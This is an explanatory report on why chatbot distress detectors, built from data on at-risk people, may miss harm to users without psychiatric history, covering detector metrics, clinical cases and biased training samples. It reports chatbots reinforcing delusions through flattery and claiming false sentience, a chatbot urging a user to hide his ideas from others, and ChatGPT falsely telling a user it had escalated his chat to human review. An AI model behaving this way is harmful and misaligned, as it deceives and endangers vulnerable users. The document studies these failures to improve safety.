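# Why safety classifiers tuned on at-risk people miss harm to ordinary users

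## How distress detectors work and what counts as a miss

A distress detector is a classifier or model that scores messages or conversations for signs of suicide risk, self-harm, psychosis, mania or similar trouble. Chatbot companies use these detectors because people bring chatbots much more than work questions, and because so many people use them. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users. The practice is recent. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators in early 2025 were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

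Developers build these detectors largely from scenarios written by clinicians and the words of at-risk people: patients, people who report a diagnosis and people who post where others discuss distress. Many chatbot users belong to none of these groups. Some people with no known psychiatric history have got worse over weeks of chatting, and detectors tuned on at-risk people may overlook them.

### From a message to a response

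Joan, an invented user, plans delivery routes for a wholesaler and has never seen a psychiatrist. In the first week she asks a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas. In the second week she asks why her routes keep falling into the same pattern, and the chatbot praises the question. By the fourth week she is sleeping two hours a night, believes she has found a law that governs every network from roads to nerves, and is drafting letters to government agencies. She feels wonderful and never mentions death or self-harm.

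*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually full public description of a detector for Cerebral, an American online mental health provider whose patients write to their care teams by chat. To provide examples for the detector, three labellers trained by crisis specialists read 1,202 messages and marked each one that needed a specialist's attention because of possible suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury. A random sample of 596 messages contained only 17 crises, so the team also used a log of known crises and labelled what those patients had written in the seven days before their crises.

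A detector's labels limit what it can find. Under Cerebral's rules, a labeller would be right to mark Joan's letters as non-crisis messages. Chatbot detectors also vary in scope. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for suicide and self-harm. In the same account, its remedy for delusions was to train Claude to flatter less. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes broader written guides, or taxonomies, that cover psychosis, mania and, as a less severe signal, isolated delusions. Georgetown Law (2025) objects that OpenAI neither explains its choice of categories nor describes in detail how it identified problem exchanges, so an outsider cannot tell whether the categories cover Joan.

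Cerebral's model then scores messages in two stages. It first checks every message against a list of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness", and only messages that contain at least one of them go on to the second stage. There, a logistic regression adds up weights for words and short phrases and converts the total into a probability. Joan's exultant prose would probably match nothing on the list. The list missed even some patients in crisis, because nobody had thought to include phrases they used, such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist".

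A general-purpose language model with written instructions can do the same job as a purpose-built classifier. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes using one to read the whole preceding dialogue at every turn and judge whether the conversation has become parasocial, meaning that the user is forming a one-sided bond with the chatbot. It scores the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages, which could matter a great deal for someone like Joan. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed over a million words of chats in which ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released, and Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement". This result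 measures the chatbot's conduct and doesn't diagnose Brooks, but a long run of such replies might be a better warning than anything he typed.

How much text the model sees at once matters too. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguish between the single message, the conversation, the series of sessions and the account. Most of Joan's messages are harmless on their own, and the change from the first week to the fourth shows only at the higher levels. OpenAI has begun to work at those levels with "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next for a limited time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a sleepless month spent on a great discovery would not normally produce one.

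A detector flags a message only when its score is above a threshold, and choosing the threshold means deciding how bad each kind of error is. Swaminathan's team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one missed crisis, and settled on 20. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a message is worth flagging when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the message is a true crisis. For a model whose probabilities are accurate, this means flagging messages when *p* is above 1/21, or about 0.048. Cerebral's cut-off was lower, at 0.01.

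Chatbot companies rarely publish such numbers, but some appear in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. The complaint, quoted by Tech Policy Press, alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If the company had acted only on scores above 90%, it would have passed over 354 of the 377. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) concedes that its safeguards failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was, and says the company was adjusting its thresholds.

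The last step is responding to a flag. At Cerebral, an alert went to a crisis specialist, typically within about ten minutes of the patient's message. The wait had previously averaged over nine hours. On Claude's website, a flag brings up a banner with helplines. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme that also lets users nominate a friend or relative as a contact. When software detects talk of self-harm, the chatbot warns the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff review the case, ideally within an hour, before any notice goes out.

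Joan would gain little from any of this. She has no reason to nominate anyone, the scheme covers only self-harm, and she would think a suicide helpline was meant for someone else. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a similar user, who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically announces that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The company wrote that ChatGPT at that time might not have recognised the danger and might have reinforced the idea by showing curiosity. It promised an update that would bring such a person back to the facts and recommend rest.

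### Counting hits and misses

The standard measures of a detector all come from a two-by-two table. In an invented example, 1,000 people each have one conversation, and careful assessment finds 100 of them in real trouble.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In real trouble | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not in trouble | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are in real trouble, and flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. Its *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of true cases it flags, here 80%. The 20 true cases it doesn't flag are false negatives, or misses. Its *specificity* is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves alone, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Its *positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of its flags that are right, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The *base rate* is the share of the whole group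 in real trouble, here 10%. It is far lower in live chatbot traffic, which lowers precision and pushes companies towards higher thresholds.

A detector's sensitivity can differ greatly between groups, and a single overall figure doesn't show this. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in trouble have a psychiatric history and 20 don't. If the detector flags 72 of the first group and 8 of the second, its overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it is 90% for people with a history and 40% for people without one. No company or research group appears to have published separate figures for these two groups for a chatbot detector.

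Such tables are harder to fill in with real data. Cerebral's system handled 102,471 patient messages in October 2022, about 0.5% of them crises, and its reported sensitivity was 97.5%. That figure covers only messages that the word list let through. Swaminathan and colleagues give the number of crises the list screened out as 4 in one place and 28 in another, which puts the sensitivity of the whole system at about 97% or 93%, respectively. Specialists learned of an unflagged crisis only when other staff reported it, and the team assumed that all other unflagged messages were harmless.

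A detector's sensitivity and specificity can also change with the messages it is tested on. Cerebral's detector had a specificity of 12% in an earlier test, against 97% in October at the same threshold. The team attributes the difference largely to the mix of messages. The earlier set included non-crisis messages from the days before a crisis, which are hard to tell from crisis messages. Statisticians call this a spectrum effect. Joan would change the mix of true cases, because she is a true case who does not resemble those in the training data.

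### Present distress, future events and failures to act

Cerebral's labels describe what a message showed when the patient wrote it. Predicting whether the writer will attempt suicide next year is a separate task, which has to be checked against whether an attempt follows. Saltz and Leibowicz say that nobody can predict a suicide with any certainty. They quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The best predictors are earlier suicide attempts and self-harm, but most AI systems have no access to that history.

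So a missing history hurts prediction more than detection, because it removes a predictor's best input, while a detector of present distress can in principle work from the conversation alone. Misses also start at different times for the two tasks. In Joan's first week, a detector that ignores her spreadsheet question is correct, but a system meant to predict her fourth week has already failed. By the fourth week, both have failed. On some days in between, two competent clinicians might well disagree about whether she was ill yet, so any count of misses depends on when the person counting decides her illness began.

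A chatbot can also recognise a crisis but fail to respond usefully. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study for the data company Scale AI, tested 25 chatbot models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it omitted at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. Only 5.5% of these conversations offered no route to human help at any point. Models also failed to recognise crises, with the weakest meeting 20.2% of the recognition criteria and the strongest 93.3%. The benchmark grades chatbots' replies, so it cannot measure a separate classifier working in the background.

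Outside the laboratory, failures to act are more mundane. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that someone in crisis may struggle to set up the trusted-contact scheme. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with millions of messages. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened to him, it told him it had sent the conversation for human review. Adler confirmed with OpenAI that ChatGPT cannot do this. The Raine complaint, if accurate, also describes a failure after detection, because the system had raised flags. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Strictly, a false negative is only a failure to flag. Counting failures to act as false negatives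 would inflate the miss rate and lead engineers to fix the wrong part of the system.

### What "no history" can mean

News reports and court filings use the phrase loosely, with at least four meanings. It can mean that the person had no diagnosis, or that they had no treatment. Both describe contact with medicine and are weak evidence of health, since Saltz and Leibowicz note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. A stricter meaning is that the person had no earlier symptoms. Only a careful interview could establish this, and even then people may forget symptoms or be too ashamed to report them. The strictest meaning is that the person had no vulnerability at all, whether from family history, sleep loss, drugs or bereavement, which is probably impossible to show for anyone.

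Someone with no history of mental illness can still have an undiagnosed disorder. Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks had no such history, but that he came out of the episode worried that he had one. In Cerebral's data, 17% of patients in the training set and about 4% of those in the October test had no diagnosis when they sent their first message. But all of them had signed up for mental health care, so they are poor stand-ins for Joan. The team also didn't analyse them separately, as the only subgroup it examined was patients aged 18 to 21.

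A chatbot company ordinarily knows none of the four directly. It has what the user types and whatever it keeps from earlier chats, which is sometimes a lot. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that OpenAI's court filing relies on Raine having told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it. But if a user discloses nothing, the company cannot tell whether she has been in hospital three times or has never felt low. The workable category is therefore users with *no known history*, meaning no recorded or reported diagnosis, treatment or crisis before the harm. This category leaves open how vulnerable they were. Companies cannot sort their misses by a history they do not know, which helps to explain why the split in sensitivity is missing.

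### Three separate claims

The suspicion that detectors miss harm to ordinary users includes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people with no known history come to harm while using chatbots. Well-documented cases can show that this happens, but not how often. The second is that detectors miss these people more often than they miss others. Testing that means comparing a detector's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, in each group, which requires true cases from both. The second claim could be false even if the harm is common, because a detector might miss cases in both groups at the same rate.

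The remaining claim is that the gap exists because developers trained on an at-risk population. Thresholds, narrow categories and message-by-message scoring could each cause a gap too. To isolate the effect of the training data, a researcher would have to change the people in it, keep everything else the same and see whether the gap narrowed. Joan's case shows how easy it is to blame the training population wrongly. A detector that detects only self-harm would miss her, but it would also miss a patient with a long record of mania who was in the same state. Adding thousands of ordinary users to its training data would help neither of them unless someone also changed the labels.

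## What is known about harm to users with no psychiatric history

Some people with no known psychiatric history have become seriously ill while using chatbots. Doctors have described a few such cases in enough detail to establish this, but it is much less clear how common they are. In one hospital's records, previously healthy people make up about 11% of the patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use. The Guardian reported in March 2026 that, according to a support group, more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness.

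### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the center's progress notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related keywords. The records covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. The team kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and two raters read the notes and removed chance keyword matches.

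This left 73 patients. Seventeen had used AI harmlessly, for instance to find recipes. Another 28 had delusions that featured AI but no documented chatbot use. The other 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse, and their records look like this:

| Patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use | Number | Share of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 | 60.7% |
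| Had earlier outpatient treatment | 24 | 85.7% |
| Had taken psychiatric medication | 25 | 89.3% |
| Had an earlier psychiatric admission | 16 | 57.1% |
| Classed as previously healthy, with the chatbot setting off new symptoms | 3 | 10.7% |

The 17 first-episode patients in the first row had never before come to psychiatrists with psychotic symptoms, but they could have had years of depression, anxiety or addiction. Only four of the 28 patients had no earlier outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 had been in treatment before. By the same arithmetic, at least 14 of the 17 had taken psychiatric medication and at least five had been in a psychiatric hospital. These figures assume that the recorded care came before the episode, since the published letter does not explain how the team dated it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes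 a 19-year-old who entered a first-episode programme with a history of social anxiety, for which a school counsellor had treated him.

The figure of three previously healthy patients is uncertain too. The raters sorted the 28 patients by the chatbot's role, judging it a "catalyst" of new symptoms in three, an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 and the object of the delusions in six. One patient fitted no category. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes an amplifier as something that reinforces prodromal symptoms, the early signs that come before a first episode. Someone can have those for months without telling a doctor, so a few of the 18 may have had no known psychiatric history either. The sample is also small, and a standard 95% confidence interval for three cases out of 28 runs from about 2% to 28%. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that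 nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

Their firmer result is that first episodes were much more common among the 28 than among the harmless users (17.6%) or the patients who had delusions about AI without documented chatbot use (28.5%). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That may be right, but clinicians also tend to take a fuller history when psychosis is new, which makes them more likely to record chatbot use.

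The 28 patients amount to 0.013% of everyone in the search. The team sees this as close to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's counts users whose messages look worrying, while Vanderbilt's counts patients who reached a psychiatric service, were diagnosed with psychosis and had a clinician who recorded their chatbot use. Joan, the invented route planner with no psychiatric record, would appear in the Vanderbilt data only if somebody got her to the hospital.

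Aarhus University's *New research* reports a similar but broader search, in which a Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have done harm. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, but the team also found suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania. Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down, and nobody had asked patients about chatbots systematically. The study shows that harm happens among psychiatric patients, but it can't show how many healthy people are harmed, because everyone in it had already been in contact with psychiatric services.

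### The Human Line Project

The other figure comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded in March 2025 while his uncle was in hospital. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* describes the uncle as otherwise stable until he became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson found the first members on Reddit, where people were posting their stories, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. In January 2026 the group had about 200 members, and WAER (2026), a public radio station, reports that some were friends and relatives rather than affected users. It is unclear whether a percentage of "members" includes these friends and relatives.

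*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) provides better data on the people who contact the group. It analyses 185 reports sent through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Brisson is a co-author, but researchers at King's College London coded the reports independently. Harmed users wrote 95 of the reports, and 52 of these users (54.7%) had a psychiatric diagnosis. The other 45% or so reported none, which is well below 60%.

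Relatives, partners and friends wrote the other 90 reports, using a form that didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, though eight mentioned one anyway. Across both sets, 60 of the 185 reports (32.4%) mention a diagnosis. The remaining 67.6% may include users who had one, because nearly half of all the reports came from people who weren't asked. It is unclear whether the group calculated its own figure this way.

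The King's raters also suspected that 44.9% of the reports described the start of a new mental illness. They often disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They suspected new illness in 58.9% of the reports from relatives and friends but in only 31.6% of those from users themselves. A relative may not know about earlier psychiatric treatment, such as antidepressants taken at university, while a user who is still deluded may not think he has been ill at all.

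### Why the two samples differ so much

A hospital study and a support group could find very different shares of people with a psychiatric history even if both drew from the same population. Suppose 1,000 people are harmed while using chatbots, and half of them have a psychiatric history. In this example, 40% of those with a history end up in the hospital study, because they already see clinicians who take notes, but only 5% of the others do. Suppose also that people without a history are twice as likely to find the support group.

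| | With a history | Without a history | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmed users | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| In the hospital study | 200 | 25 | 11% |
| In the support group | 25 | 50 | 67% |

In general, if *a* is the chance that a harmed person without a history enters the sample and *b* is the chance for a person with one, then

observed odds of no history = true odds × *a*/*b*.

In the example, *a*/*b* is 1/8 for the hospital and 2 for the support group. Nobody has measured either ratio in real life, so nobody can correct the published figures.

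The directions at least are plausible. A patient with long-standing schizophrenia has many appointments, and each gives a clinician another chance to mention a chatbot. Only 55 of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project mention a health professional, and 39 mention a hospital admission. Some people probably left these details out, but many others may never have appeared in any medical record. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who have a "spiritual awakening" with a chatbot, which can be destabilising without anyone recognising it as mental illness.

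The support group may overrepresent people with no psychiatric history. If someone without a history suddenly believes that he has awakened a machine, his family has good reason to look for an explanation and blame the chatbot, whereas the family of someone with earlier psychotic episodes may blame the illness and never look for a group. The group's purpose could also affect which cases it collects, since Tech Policy Press reports that Brisson saw evidence of harm as the best way to compel regulation. The samples contain different kinds of harm, too. Every Vanderbilt patient had a psychotic disorder, but the King's raters found clear delusions in only 55.1% of the group's reports.

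### Two patients

Case reports can check whether a user has a psychiatric history. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, first for mundane tasks and then to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him or download his consciousness, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. When she grew more convinced, it reassured her that she was not crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and certain that she could speak to him.

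She had not been psychotic before, but she had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant. Antipsychotic medication cleared the delusions. Three months later, after her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she slept badly while travelling and the delusions returned. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" and which did little to encourage the delusions.

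A Danish man in his twenties, whose psychiatrists published his case in August 2026, had no personal or family history of mental illness. He took no drugs, and his blood tests were normal. He had been using ChatGPT for everyday tasks and his master's thesis when he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him, and over the next four weeks he and the chatbot developed a story in which he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT called his ideas groundbreaking and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He contacted politicians and spent two days roaming the grounds of parliament.

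His family took him to hospital, where he told staff that some of his ideas had come up while he was writing to ChatGPT, but the staff did not pursue this. His psychiatrist learned how large a part the chatbot had played only months later, after the man read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. A search of his hospital notes might have found the word "ChatGPT" but would have revealed little about the harm. The final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

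Nothing in his chat log suggests that ChatGPT treated his state as a concern, but a classifier running in the background would not show up in the log.

He had no previous diagnosis, and when his doctors asked about earlier low or elated periods, they found none. But he had been under heavy strain. A relative was dying, both his parents had recently been diagnosed with serious illnesses, he had a thesis to finish, and a foot injury kept him from exercising.

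Julia Sheffield, a psychologist who co-wrote the Vanderbilt study, also encountered seven people who had become deluded through conversations with chatbots. *Chatbots May Spark Delusions Even in People With No Mental Illness*, published by MindSite News, reports that one of them had no history of mental illness and had only wanted reassurance after a big purchase.

### New illness or hidden predisposition

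The Danish man's psychiatrists think the chatbot helped to cause his illness, and he is sure it did. The order of events supports them. He was well before he began writing to the chatbot for hours, and in the log each delusion grows as the chatbot confirms it. This sort of encouragement is common in other logs too. All the participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had reported harm, and in every case the chatbot had misrepresented its sentience or abilities.

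Timing also provides some evidence. Morrin and colleagues had onset dates for 86 of their reports, and most fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. If a product change brought on a wave of illness, predisposition alone would be unlikely to explain it. But the number of users was also growing, and the group opened its form in August 2025, when people would naturally report events from recent months.

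Pierre and colleagues suspect that some people described in the press as healthy had risk factors that a careful history would have found, such as undiagnosed mood disorders, lost sleep, recent trauma, cannabis use, relatives with psychosis or an interest in the supernatural. Ms A's relapse fits this view because the chatbot contributed so little to it, which suggests that sleep loss and stimulants could have been enough. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, add that unrecognised symptoms may drive a person to use a chatbot heavily, and the heavy use then looks like the cause.

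Some cases must also be coincidence. If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, then among a billion chatbot users, 250,000 would have one each year even if chatbots were harmless. Many of them would be talking to a chatbot as they became ill, and their delusions might well be about the chatbot.

A survey by Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, suggests how much hidden risk there could be. They gave 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 a questionnaire about early psychotic symptoms and the distress these caused, and 28% scored above the cut-off for elevated risk. Among those who used AI, 22% of the elevated-risk group used it several times a day, compared with about 10% of the others. A high score is only a reason for a fuller assessment, and a single survey can't show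 whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

This finding gives the sceptics only limited support. If more than a quarter of young adults carry some risk, a journalist's "healthy" case will often turn out to have carried it too. But most people with such scores never develop psychosis, so the risk can't by itself explain why one person fell ill in a particular month. Anyone who looks for a predisposition after the event can nearly always find one in the person's sleep, family or beliefs, which makes the claim that it was there almost impossible to refute. Finding one also doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, because both can contribute to the same illness.

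The dispute is therefore partly about degree. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that vulnerability, heavy use and a flattering chatbot combine to make people ill, which seems the most likely explanation for most cases. It is still unclear whether a chatbot can make someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well. The Danish case, which followed one man for seven months, is good evidence that it can, but not proof, because nobody knows what would have happened to him without ChatGPT. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) still listed the question as open in August 2026.

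Whether the person was healthy or had a predisposition that no doctor had recorded makes little difference for a detector, because the chatbot company knows of no psychiatric history in either case. Even Ms A, whose doctors knew her history, might have looked the same to OpenAI if she had never mentioned it in the chat. The dispute matters more for prevention, because warning vulnerable people to stay away from chatbots would protect few users if healthy people can fall ill too.

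### How to measure the true share

Estimating the share of harmed users who had no psychiatric history requires recruiting people before anyone knows who will come to harm. Researchers could recruit chatbot users at random from the general population and interview them at the start about past symptoms, treatment, drug use and family illness. They would then follow everyone for a year or more, including those who stopped using chatbots or never saw a doctor. Clinicians who didn't know a participant's history would decide who had become ill. The share of new cases without a history would then be a meaningful estimate, because having a history would not affect who entered the study.

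Such a study would have to be very large. If one user in 2,000 became seriously ill each year, following 200,000 people for a year would yield about 100 cases. If half of those people had no psychiatric history, the margin of error on that share would still be about plus or minus ten percentage points. To learn whether chatbots caused the illnesses, researchers would also need to compare heavy and light users who started with similar risks.

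In a cheaper design, staff at the clinics in one region would ask every patient with new psychosis or mania the same questions about chatbots, whether or not the patient brought the subject up. Au Yeung and colleagues propose a "technological history" of this kind, covering night-time use, attachment to the chatbot and, with consent, the transcripts. Researchers would then use health records and interviews with relatives to establish who had been ill before. Finding cases would no longer depend on whether a clinician happened to write down "ChatGPT", but the study would still leave out people who never sought care, so researchers would also need to survey the wider population.

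UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study UCSF is planning with Stanford, which will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. The study could show whether people with and without a psychiatric history write differently as they become ill. Because it recruits patients, it can't show how many of the people harmed had no such history.

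## Where the training examples come from and what they leave out

Chatbot companies publish little about the examples they use to build distress detectors. Academic researchers have published far more about theirs, mostly for models that detect depression in social media posts. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 such studies and found that about 80% had not sampled people at random, 63.8% used Twitter and more than 90% used English.

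Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, recorded how researchers in 67 newer studies decided which people or texts to label as depressed. In 76.5% of the studies, human annotators, sometimes helped by software, judged the text itself. Another 10.3% used symptom questionnaires, 5.9% relied on people's own statements that they had a diagnosis, and only 7.4% used a clinician's assessment or a medical record. Most of these are proxy labels, which stand in for a clinical assessment.

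An annotator labeling a post has only the information the model will be given. If the post doesn't show the writer's trouble, the annotator labels it healthy, and a model that does the same is counted as correct. This may be one reason models do better at classifying single posts than whole users. In Tang and colleagues' analysis, predictions correlated at 0.75 with the labels of single posts but at only 0.53 with the labels of whole users.

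### Who gets into the data

Some researchers identify at-risk people by their own statements about a diagnosis. *SMHD* (Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues, 2018) searched Reddit posts from 2006 to 2017 for statements such as "I was officially diagnosed with ADHD last year". The researchers counted a user as diagnosed if the name of one of nine conditions appeared within 40 characters of such a phrase. When they checked a sample by hand, 95.8% of the matches were correct. They deleted every post about mental health, so that a model could not succeed by spotting the word "depression", and kept only users who had at least 50 other posts. The main dataset contains 20,406 diagnosed users and 335,952 controls.

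To get into SMHD as a diagnosed user, a person has to fall ill, see a doctor, accept the diagnosis and write about it in public. Joan, the invented route planner, would be left out because she never sees a doctor. SMHD also includes 14,139 users who report depression but only 1,331 who report schizophrenia, so a model trained on it gets many more examples of sadness than of psychosis.

Mental health forums don't require a diagnosis. *Transfer Learning for Risk Classification of Social Media Posts* uses 1,588 posts from the support forum ReachOut.com, labeled by how urgently a moderator should respond. Someone who has never seen a doctor can post there, but only after deciding that she needs support. A minority of members can also write a disproportionate share of a forum's posts. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses posts from communities for seven disorders on Weibo, a Chinese social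 network. Members who had explicitly disclosed a diagnosis or treatment, or in some cases a relative's, made up 9% to 29% of each community but wrote 35% to 62% of its posts. In the autism communities, fewer than one member in ten wrote 59% of the posts.

Crisis lines and telehealth services supply messages from people in acute danger, and their staff can often say what happened next. Cerebral trained its detector on such messages. These sources leave out people who don't think they are in trouble, and they contain little ordinary talk. A detector trained only on patients' messages to their care teams can't learn what four weeks of spreadsheet questions normally look like.

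Clinicians who write scenarios can include anyone they can imagine, without having to recruit them. OpenAI's example of the sleepless man who says he is invincible is close to Joan. But clinicians mostly imagine the kinds of people they have met at work, and short scenarios tend to state symptoms outright. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), which turns questionnaire items into test material for language models, includes an invented disclosure that begins, "Recently, I've been feeling low and finding it hard to feel hopeful." A detector trained on sentences like this would learn to recognise people who describe their own symptoms, which Joan wouldn't do because she believes she has made a discovery.

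### How selection shapes the model

A classifier also needs negative examples, which in SMHD are Reddit users who seem healthy. Cohan and colleagues removed any candidate who had ever posted in a mental health forum or used a mental health term. This was reasonable because diagnosed users were more likely than others to use words such as "depressed", even when discussing politics. But the rule can't remove people who are ill and never mention it. If Joan had written 50 posts about logistics in forums that diagnosed users also visited, she would have qualified as a healthy control.

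Nobody knows how many of SMHD's controls have an undisclosed condition. If one in 20 did, there would be about 16,800 of them, nearly as many as the diagnosed users.

Mislabelled controls would do limited harm if they wrote like everyone else who is ill. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that someone who writes text *x* is ill, and let *e*(*x*) be the probability that an ill person who writes this way has disclosed a diagnosis. A model that learns to separate disclosers from everyone else learns the product of the two:

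score(*x*) = *e*(*x*) × *p*(*x*).

The probability that an ill person discloses, *e*, almost certainly varies with how people write. If it were the same for everyone, all scores would shrink by the same factor and a lower threshold would correct for this. Suppose two users are each 60% likely to be ill. Half of the ill people who write like the first user disclose, so her score is 0.30. Only 2% of those who write like the second do, so her score is 0.012. A threshold of 0.10 flags the first and misses the second, although they are equally likely to be ill. Cohan and colleagues' rule for controls would widen this gap, because it removes undiagnosed people who talk about mental health from the control group and keeps those who never do.

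When a dataset keeps posts about mental health, the model can also take a shortcut by learning the words people use to disclose their condition. Liu, Biester and Mihalcea (2023), in *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data*, note that depression models tend to pick up direct discussion of mental health instead of subtler signs of depression. They trained classifiers only on posts from before each user's diagnosis and tested them on people whose labels came from a survey. Many types of classifier did better than when trained on all the posts.

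*How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why earlier posts are useful. It followed 739 Reddit users through the year before and the year after they disclosed a diagnosis. For six of the eight conditions, the language of distress in the year before disclosure was strongest in the final month, so a detector can use signs that appear before people name their condition. But for five conditions, the theme that grew most before disclosure was the search for a clinical explanation. These users already suspected that they were ill. The study also included only people who went on to disclose, and its strict criteria reduced 83,140 candidates to 739.

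A single disclosure also usually determines the label for everything its author wrote over several years, including posts from when she was well. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that nobody had examined how this affects what models learn. Conversely, if a person with no history became unwell by her fourth week of chatting, a "healthy" label based on her first week would be wrong.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

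Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Statisticians separate it into three kinds, which affect a detector in different ways. Let *x* be the text and *y* the writer's true state.

*Covariate shift* means the mix of texts changes, while the chance that a given text comes from someone in trouble stays the same. Forum posts are mostly about feelings, whereas many chatbot messages are about errands. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, found that only 5.7% of conversations were about mental health among people with at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 3.1% among the others. A model that gave the right answer for every possible text would still work after this shift, but real models are reliable only on the kinds of text they were trained on,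 so they are unreliable on a message that mixes delivery routes with a law of the universe.

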